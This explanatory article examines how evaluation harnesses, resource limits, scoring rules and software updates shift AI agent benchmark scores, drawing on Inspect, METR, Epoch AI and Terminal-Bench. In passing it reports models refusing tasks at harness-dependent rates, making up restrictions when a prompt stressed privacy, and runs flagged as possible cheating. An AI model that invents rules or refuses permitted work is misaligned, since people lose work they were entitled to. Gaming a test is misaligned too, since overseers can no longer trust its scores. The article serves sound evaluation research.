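Zhang and colleagues found larger effects. They point to a reversal on SWE-bench-45, a set of 45 long programming tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 36.1 to 30.6 in Codex CLI, and MiniMax won by 62.8 to 32.2 in OpenCode. DeepSeek's lead comes from only 10 more successes in 180 attempts, so chance could explain it. The scores on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts, contain a more convincing reversal between the same two models:

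| | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 29.0 | 50.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 12.7 | 87.0 |

DeepSeek scored more than twice as high as MiniMax in the Pi harness, but MiniMax was far ahead in Codex. The harness mattered less on VitaBench, a test of customer-service conversations, where changing it moved MiniMax's score by only 6 points.

### Choosing a harness to share

Both studies leave open the possibility of finding a workable shared harness. Yao and colleagues used some of the tasks to choose harnesses and the rest to test the choice. Compared with using one harness for all models, choosing a separate one for each changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points in either direction, but raised the share of tasks with full marks by about 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points.

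Zhang and colleagues calculated how close each model's score in a given harness came to its best score. For each benchmark, they divided the model's score in that harness by its best score in any of the four harnesses, then averaged the results over the six benchmarks. A harness that gave the model its best score on every benchmark would get 100%.

| | MiniMax M3 | Kimi K2.7 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
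| OpenCode | 86.9 | 87.1 | 88.6 |
| Pi CLI | 73.7 | 76.2 | 81.7 |
| Codex CLI | 72.4 | 60.5 | 91.2 |
| DeepAgents | 60.6 | 61.3 | 71.3 |

OpenCode is a good candidate for a shared harness, mainly because each model loses about the same share of its best score in it. Qwen scores highest in Codex CLI, but Kimi scores far below its best there, so comparing the two in Codex would favour Qwen. This supports the warning about production agents, although it doesn't show that OpenAI's models would gain from Codex, since this comparison didn't include them. Three models are also too few to show that OpenCode affects models equally in general.

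*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that, for four of five models, the best harness also differed between collections of tasks. Claude models did best in Claude Code on two collections, but in OpenHands on Terminal-Bench. An evaluator who wants to use each model's strongest setup would therefore have to look for it again on every benchmark. Trying several harnesses and publishing the highest score also favours whichever model has more lucky runs or gets more tries. Choosing the harness on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another, as Yao and colleagues did, avoids this.

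### Unfinished runs and the ranking of harnesses

The rule for counting stopped runs can change which harness looks best. Zhang and colleagues call a run clean if it ends normally and leaves a result the scorer can read, even if that result is wrong. Some runs that aren't clean still earn points because the agent had done the work before something cut it off.

On SWE-bench-45, MiniMax scored 31.1 in DeepAgents and 30.6 in Codex CLI under the benchmark's own rules. If only clean runs can earn points, its DeepAgents score drops to 25.6 and its Codex CLI score stays the same, so Codex CLI moves ahead.

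The effect is larger on ClawMark, which simulates several days of office work. When a turn reaches 30 minutes, the evaluators stop the agent, score the work done so far and move on to the next simulated day. Kimi scored 58.7 in DeepAgents, but only 53% of its runs there were clean, and the other runs contributed 17.4 of those points. In Codex CLI, every run was clean but Kimi scored 12.0, so ranking the two harnesses by clean runs gives the opposite order from ranking them by score.

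The clean-run rate doesn't separate refusals from other endings. A model that declines the task and stops may well produce a clean run, because the rate doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. A run in which a filter refusal crashes the harness would not be clean. The six error categories in Harness-Bench don't include refusals either.

### The same model can refuse more in one harness

The LatchBio results mentioned earlier suggest that the harness's effect on refusal rates depends on the model, since Claude Fable 5.1 refused more in Pi and Claude Opus 5 generally refused more in Claude Code. Fable 5.1's refusal rate was 49% in Pi and 17% in Claude Code. If it solved 60% of the tasks it didn't refuse in each harness, its raw success rates would be about 30% in Pi and 50% in Claude Code, with no difference in skill.

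A comparison of whole harnesses can't show whether a difference came from the system prompt, the tool descriptions or the way the harness responds to a block. In another evaluation, Claude Code switched to a second model when the filter intervened, which could make refusals look rarer than they were.

Singh's office tasks isolate the effect of one part of the harness, the system prompt. Models made up restrictions more often when it told them to prioritise privacy. But the tools had failed in those tests, so the result may not apply to refusals of tasks that an agent could complete.

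Kapoor and colleagues found that instructions also affect how often models decline to answer and how the scorer treats those responses. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, instructs agents not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then withheld answers even after finding the right information. The benchmark's instructions also call for a blank reply if the agent can't find the answer, but the harness's instructions called for a reply with a flag set to "false". Models given both instructions sometimes explained why they were abstaining, and the scorer marked the explanation as a wrong answer.

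Zhu, Sun and colleagues point out that the same request can fail under the content policy of Microsoft's Azure service but succeed through OpenAI's own API. Evaluators using a shared harness therefore have to keep the provider's service constant as well as their own software.

### Crossed tests that report end states

To settle more of this dispute, evaluators would have to run each model in several harnesses, including a neutral one and the providers' own. They would need to repeat each run under the same external limits and publish the end states for every combination. The cost isn't prohibitive. Yao and colleagues report an average of $0.249 per task, which puts the total for their runs on paid models at about $4,000. Making four attempts at each of those runs would cost about $16,000, though harder tasks would cost more.

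End states can explain why a ranking changes. Suppose the two invented models from earlier made 100 attempts in each harness, with these results:

| | A in X | A in Y | B in X | B in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 60 | 50 | 48 | 66 |
| Refusals | 2 | 2 | 27 | 3 |
| Limit stops | 3 | 18 | 5 | 6 |
| Other failures | 35 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Excluding refusals | 61% | 51% | 66% | 68% |

B's low score in harness X comes mostly from refusals, and once they are excluded, B leads in both harnesses. This doesn't prove that B is more capable, because the refused tasks may have been harder than the rest. The evaluator can now rerun those tasks with access under which B doesn't refuse, and change the prompt and the tool descriptions one at a time to find out what triggers the refusals. In harness Y, A hit a limit 18 times, so raising the limit might recover some of the lost successes, but changing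 the filter would not.

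## Comparing results after the harness has changed

Using one harness for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the harness changes over time. AISI released 27 versions of Inspect between 30 August and 31 October 2026. A model tested in August and one tested in October probably ran under slightly different rules, even if Inspect is the harness named in both reports.

Readers can compare two models' scores directly if none of the harness changes made between the two runs affects either model's score on that benchmark. Otherwise, the evaluator has to rerun the older model on the new harness, or measure the effect of the changes and correct for it.

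### Inspect's releases in September and October 2026

Most entries in AISI's release notes concern log files, the log viewer or sandbox security, and are unlikely to affect scores. A few describe changes to when an attempt stops, what the model sees or how Inspect counts the result.

Since 6 October, Inspect has blocked further model calls once an attempt's usage equals or exceeds its token or cost limit. Suppose an attempt has used exactly 500,000 of its 500,000 tokens when the model is about to submit the right flag. An older version would presumably have sent the call, and the attempt would have succeeded. The new version ends the attempt, which scores zero. But if each turn adds about 10,000 tokens, only about one in 10,000 of the attempts that reach the limit will land on it exactly, so this change alone is no reason to reject an older score.

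A change on 31 October could matter more. Inspect can run an outside agent, such as Claude Code, inside the sandbox, and a "bridge" lets that agent call tools that run on the evaluator's machine. In older versions, reaching a limit inside one of these tools ended the whole attempt. Now the attempt continues, and the agent can try something else. Scores may therefore rise for agents that use bridged tools but stay the same for Inspect's own ReAct agent.

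The third case concerns prompts that combine text with images. Inspect used to move the text after the images when it filled in a prompt template, but since 9 October it has kept the evaluator's order. AISI warns that if an evaluation puts text first, its "baselines may shift on rerun". Scores could rise or fall, and the change could differ between models. It could also affect every attempt at such a task, not just those that reach a limit. Text-only benchmarks are unaffected.

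Some updates change how much work an attempt can do before it reaches a limit. On 6 October, Inspect began pricing each request at the rates of the model that answered it. Before that, it apparently priced a fallback model's replies at the first model's rates, so an attempt that switches to a cheaper model can now run for longer under the same cost limit. On 19 October, AISI fixed an undercount of usage in calls with several billed requests, so some attempts now reach a token limit sooner.

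Several updates in the same two months changed how Inspect handles refusals or fallbacks. The effects in this table assume a run that tolerates errors:

| Date | Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September | Evaluators can turn on fail_on_refusal | None unless they do |
| 16 September | Cached requests to Claude no longer fail after a fallback model has answered a turn | More attempts with fallbacks finish |
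| 22 September | A new direct route to Meta's Muse models reports blocked prompts as content-filter stops | None on older results, since the route is new |
| 25 September | Some Grok refusals become content-filter stops instead of errors | Lower scores for Grok models that refuse |
| 1 October | OpenAI's biological-risk blocks become content-filter stops instead of errors | Lower scores for OpenAI models on some biology tasks |
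| 15 October | Inspect reports refusals by Grok and Muse models reached through LiteLLM | Higher refusal counts for these models |

Except for the new setting, each of these changes affects models from only one or two providers, so it can change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

In January 2026, METR replaced its own harness, Vivaria, with Inspect and changed its tasks at the same time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the set grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 others, changing either their definition or the estimated time a human needs to complete them. The number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

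METR made new estimates for only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to how they call tools, and some were so far behind the best models at release that they would hardly affect the trend. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, METR kept the old estimates and joined them to the new series.

The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but some changed substantially. The 50% time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5, from 138 minutes to 214, and by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 289 to 320. It fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. With estimates falling for older models and rising for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

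These differences make it risky to compare models across the two versions. Opus 4.5's new estimate is 2.3 times GPT-5's old one, but only 1.5 times GPT-5's new one.

To separate the effect of the harness from that of the tasks, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses, and three of them on the new tasks in both. The table gives their time horizons in minutes:

| | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
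|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not run | not run |

METR concludes that most of the change in its estimates came from the new tasks and from chance, and relatively little from the harness. o3's horizon on the new tasks was nearly the same in both harnesses, which supports this. On the old tasks, though, moving o3 to Inspect lowered its horizon by 17%.

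METR also compared success rates task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, which METR takes as evidence that these models were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 34% higher in Inspect than in Vivaria, but the difference in its success rates wasn't significant. This can happen because a few long tasks can move the horizon a lot without changing the average success rate much.

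On the old tasks, the five horizons changed by −35%, +5%, −17%, +34% and −7%. No single conversion factor could have adjusted all five correctly, so rerunning the models was the right choice.

### METR's correction in March 2026

On 3 March, METR corrected its estimates again, but this time the mistake was in the analysis. METR models the chance that an AI model succeeds at a task as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

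where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting procedure had included a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing its effect lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The mistake had pushed the horizons of strong and weak models in opposite directions, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a strong model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks. Its horizon is 8 hours if β is 1, but 11.3 hours if the curve is shallower, with β at 0.8. If a weak model succeeds at 20% of ten-minute tasks, the same change in β shortens its horizon from 2.5 minutes to 1.8 minutes.

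METR could make this correction without rerunning any model, because the results of the attempts hadn't changed. The January figures above predate the correction, so comparing Opus 4.5's 320 minutes with the corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, probably understates the gap between them.

Changing the set of tasks can also change one model's score much more than the others'. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to just over 7 hours. The drop was almost entirely due to a few machine-learning research tasks that it did very well on.

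### Epoch AI's upgrade of SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs its own version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. On 12 February 2026, it upgraded the harness, the environments and the token limits together. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that key models performed significantly better when re-evaluated, but it doesn't give the size of the improvement, so readers can't convert an older score into a new one.

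Epoch AI's default graph now shows only results from the new version onwards. This prevents false comparisons, but it also leaves out any older model that Epoch AI didn't rerun.

Each later update has a version number and a note on whether Epoch AI expects it to affect scores. One update fixed how reasoning tokens were counted for Google's models, and this fix could have changed when those models reached their token limit. Epoch AI didn't expect existing scores to change, because the update's fixes and additions didn't apply to any model Epoch AI had already evaluated.

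Evaluators can also use different sets of tasks. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, while OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5. Leaving out 16 tasks could raise a score by up to 3.2 percentage points, if a model solved all the others and none of those. Epoch AI expects the real effect to be far smaller. For GPT-5 Mini, leaving them out would lower a score of 59.9% to 59.8%.

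### Memory and processor limits on Terminal-Bench

The computer that runs an evaluation can change the score even if the harness and the tasks stay the same. Anthropic noticed that its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in its own infrastructure. Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut down a task's sandbox as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system let sandboxes exceed it briefly.

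Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a test of six settings, from strict enforcement to no cap at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant change |
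| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points above baseline |

Most of the attempts that crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway, so preventing those crashes made little difference at first. Above three times the recommended memory, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. The extra memory let the agent use methods that were impossible before, such as installing large software packages.

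Excluding infrastructure errors from the denominator can't make the strict and uncapped results comparable. Errors fell by 5.3 points in total, so even if every prevented error had become a success, that wouldn't explain the full 6-point gain.

The size of the effect also varied between Claude models. On one statistics task, some models started by installing a standard set of Python packages and ran out of memory under a tight limit, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less. On SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

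The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to recalibrate time, processors and memory for version 4.0. They report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or replies that exceeded the output limit. They also removed tasks that models had come to solve easily. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports that eight of the 74 tasks were removed, leaving 66, and that 20 were revised. If a model had solved 48 of the 74 tasks, including all eight that were later removed, its score would drop from 65% to 61% even if nothing else changed.

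### Changes that the log doesn't record

A provider can change a model's results without any change to the evaluator's software. GPT-5.6 Sol's Cybench score jumped after account verification, possibly for this reason. Inspect's logs don't record whether an account is verified, so Kassianik and colleagues had to add this to their results by hand. A provider may also adjust its filter between two runs, which an evaluator could see in the logs only indirectly, as a different number of blocks.

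Anthropic has also seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its API is slower when traffic is heavy, though it hasn't measured the effect formally.

The model behind a name can also change. According to AISI's release notes for 25 September, DeepSeek has retired the name "deepseek-v4-flash", and requests for it now go to the newer V4.1 Flash. Anyone who reruns an evaluation under the old name to check a harness change could therefore be testing a different model without realising it.

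Inspect now keeps more evidence about such changes. Since 6 October, it has logged the provider's identifier for each request, and since 14 October it has kept the technical headers of each response. These may help an evaluator trace a problem with the provider later, but the evaluator still needs to record the account's status.

### Bridging runs

Evaluators can measure the effect of a new version with bridging runs, as METR did when it moved to Inspect. They run several older models in both the old version and the new one, on the same tasks. For each task, they subtract a model's old success rate from its new one. The average of these differences is the model's shift:

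shift = (sum of new rate − old rate over all tasks) / number of tasks

Comparing results task by task removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks once in each version of the harness, and in the new version it solves 12 tasks it had failed and fails 8 it had solved. Its score rises by 4 points, with a standard error of about 4.5. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would give a standard error of about 7 for a model that solves half the tasks. The task-by-task estimate still has a 95% interval of roughly −5 to +13 points, so the result doesn't show that the model's underlying success rate changed.

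Evaluators therefore need several attempts per task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. A model's single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Many harness changes would have smaller effects than that.

The next step is to check whether the shifts agree. In this invented example, the new version allows more tokens per attempt, and each shift has a margin of error of 3 points:

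| | Old version | New version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 44% | +4 |
| Model B | 52% | 57% | +5 |
| Model C | 61% | 65% | +4 |

These shifts are similar, so a single correction is reasonable. The evaluator can test it by pretending that C is no longer available. Adding the average shift of A and B to C's old score predicts 65.5%, half a point above its actual new score.

Suppose that model D, which scored 48% in the old version, has been retired, and that a new model, E, scores 55% in the new version. E's uncorrected lead is 7 points. Adding the average shift of 4.3 points raises D's score to about 52%, which reduces the lead to about 3 points. The correction has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, and the scores of D and E have their own, so the evidence that E is better is weak.

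In the second example, the old version records blocks by one provider's filter as errors and leaves them out, and the new version scores them as zero. Each model makes 100 attempts, and only C comes from that provider:

| | Successes | Blocked | Old version | New version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Model B | 52 | 0 | 52% | 52% | 0 |
| Model C | 50 | 20 | 62.5% | 50% | −12.5 |

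The average shift is −4.2 points, which is wrong for every model. Applying it would lower A's score to 35.8%, although A's result hasn't changed, and would put C at 58.3%, more than 8 points too high. C's own shift would also be wrong for an older model from the same provider, unless the filter had blocked that model at a similar rate. An older model with 45 successes and 10 blocks, for example, would drop 5 points, from 50% to 45%.

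If the evaluator had bridged only A and B, the shifts would have agreed perfectly and the evaluator would have missed the problem. Agreement is therefore good evidence only for models similar to the ones tested. The bridging models should include at least one from each provider in the comparison, accessed in the same way. They should also range from weak to strong, because some changes affect strong and weak models differently and a model that already scores 98% can't gain 4 points.

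It is also important to rerun the old version of the harness, not just look up its old results. Suppose a model scored 60% in the old version last year, and now scores 52% in the old version and 57% in the new one. The new version raises the score by 5 points, and something else, perhaps a stricter filter, has lowered it by 8. Comparing 57% with last year's 60% would wrongly suggest that the new version lowers the score by 3 points.

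### Rerunning everything or rescoring stored transcripts

Rerunning every older model in the new version makes a correction unnecessary, as long as the models are still available and the provider still serves them the same way. This can be cheap on a small benchmark. At the prices that Kassianik and colleagues paid, running Cybench once on each of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 costs about $186 in total.

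Larger evaluations also take a lot of staff time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes about 1,000 runs per model. These should take about a day, but the infrastructure often breaks or the tasks need fixing, and people have to check the runs METR has flagged as possible cheating. An evaluation therefore usually takes at least one to two weeks. At one week each, testing 33 models one after another would take more than seven months. Bridging with three to five models is a sensible compromise, provided their shifts are similar.

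Rescoring takes even less compute, because the evaluator applies the new scoring rules to stored transcripts without running the tested models again. It works for changes that only affect how the harness labels or counts an attempt that has already ended. In the example with the blocked attempts, the evaluator can recalculate every score from the logs, including those of retired models. However, if the old harness automatically retried attempts that ended in errors, a retry may have replaced a blocked attempt, and rescoring would then require the transcript of the first try as well.

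Inspect had several scoring changes of this kind in September. When several grader models judged an answer and no grade had a majority, Inspect used to break the tie by the order of the graders. On 2 September, AISI changed it to leave the attempt unscored. Suppose 60 of 100 answers had counted as correct, including 8 of the 10 that were ties. Under the new rule, the score would fall from 60% to 52/90, or 58%. To compare old and new results, an evaluator can apply the new rule to the old transcripts, or use a setting that restores the old rule for the new ones.

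Rescoring can't show how attempts cut short by the old version of the harness would have ended. Like the Cybench budget replay, it can sometimes simulate a lower limit, but not a higher one.

| Change | Can rescoring repair the older results? |
|---|---|
| Blocks count as zero instead of being left out | Yes, if the log identifies them and retries haven't replaced them |
| AISI corrects a scorer | Yes, if the log contains everything the scorer needs |
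| The harness lowers a limit | Yes, if the agent couldn't see the limit |
| The harness raises a limit | Not for attempts that reached the old limit |
| A limit in a bridged tool no longer ends the attempt | Not for attempts that ended this way |
| The prompt has a different order | No |
| The sandbox has more memory | Not for attempts that the old limit affected |

A transcript alone may not be enough to rescore a run, because scorers that run tests in the sandbox need the files the agent produced. If a grader model marks the answers, the evaluator also has to use the same grader for old and new transcripts.

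When a change affects only a few attempts, rescoring can still give bounds. Suppose a model succeeded in 50 of 100 attempts, and limits in bridged tools ended 6 others. Under the new rule, its score would have been between 50% and 56%. Rerunning only those 6 attempts from the beginning would probably give too high a score, because the model would get a second try at them but not at its other failures. Continuing them from where they stopped would be fairer, but the evaluator can do this only if the harness saved the sandbox's state as well as the conversation.

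### What a run record has to contain

A later evaluator can choose between these methods only if the original one kept enough information. The main items are:

- the versions of the harness, the benchmark and the scorer, with the list of tasks and the full prompts;
- every limit and its unit, and the settings for retries, fallbacks and errors;
- the memory and processing power guaranteed to each task, and the level at which the system shuts the task down;
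- the date and time of the run, and the number of attempts in parallel;
- the model name requested, the model that answered, the provider's service and the account's verification status;
- the transcript, end state and score of every attempt, including errors and first tries that a retry replaced.

Some evaluators already publish parts of this information. Kassianik and colleagues list when each log behind their tables was created. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes in an appendix the single setup it uses for every model. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed resources and the level of use that triggers a shutdown, because using one number for both leaves no room for a brief spike in memory.

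Even a complete record of settings doesn't show which ones affect scores. Epoch AI states with each update whether it expects scores to change. Adding such a statement takes little work, and a small bridging run, which reruns older models on the new harness, can test the expectation while those models are still available.
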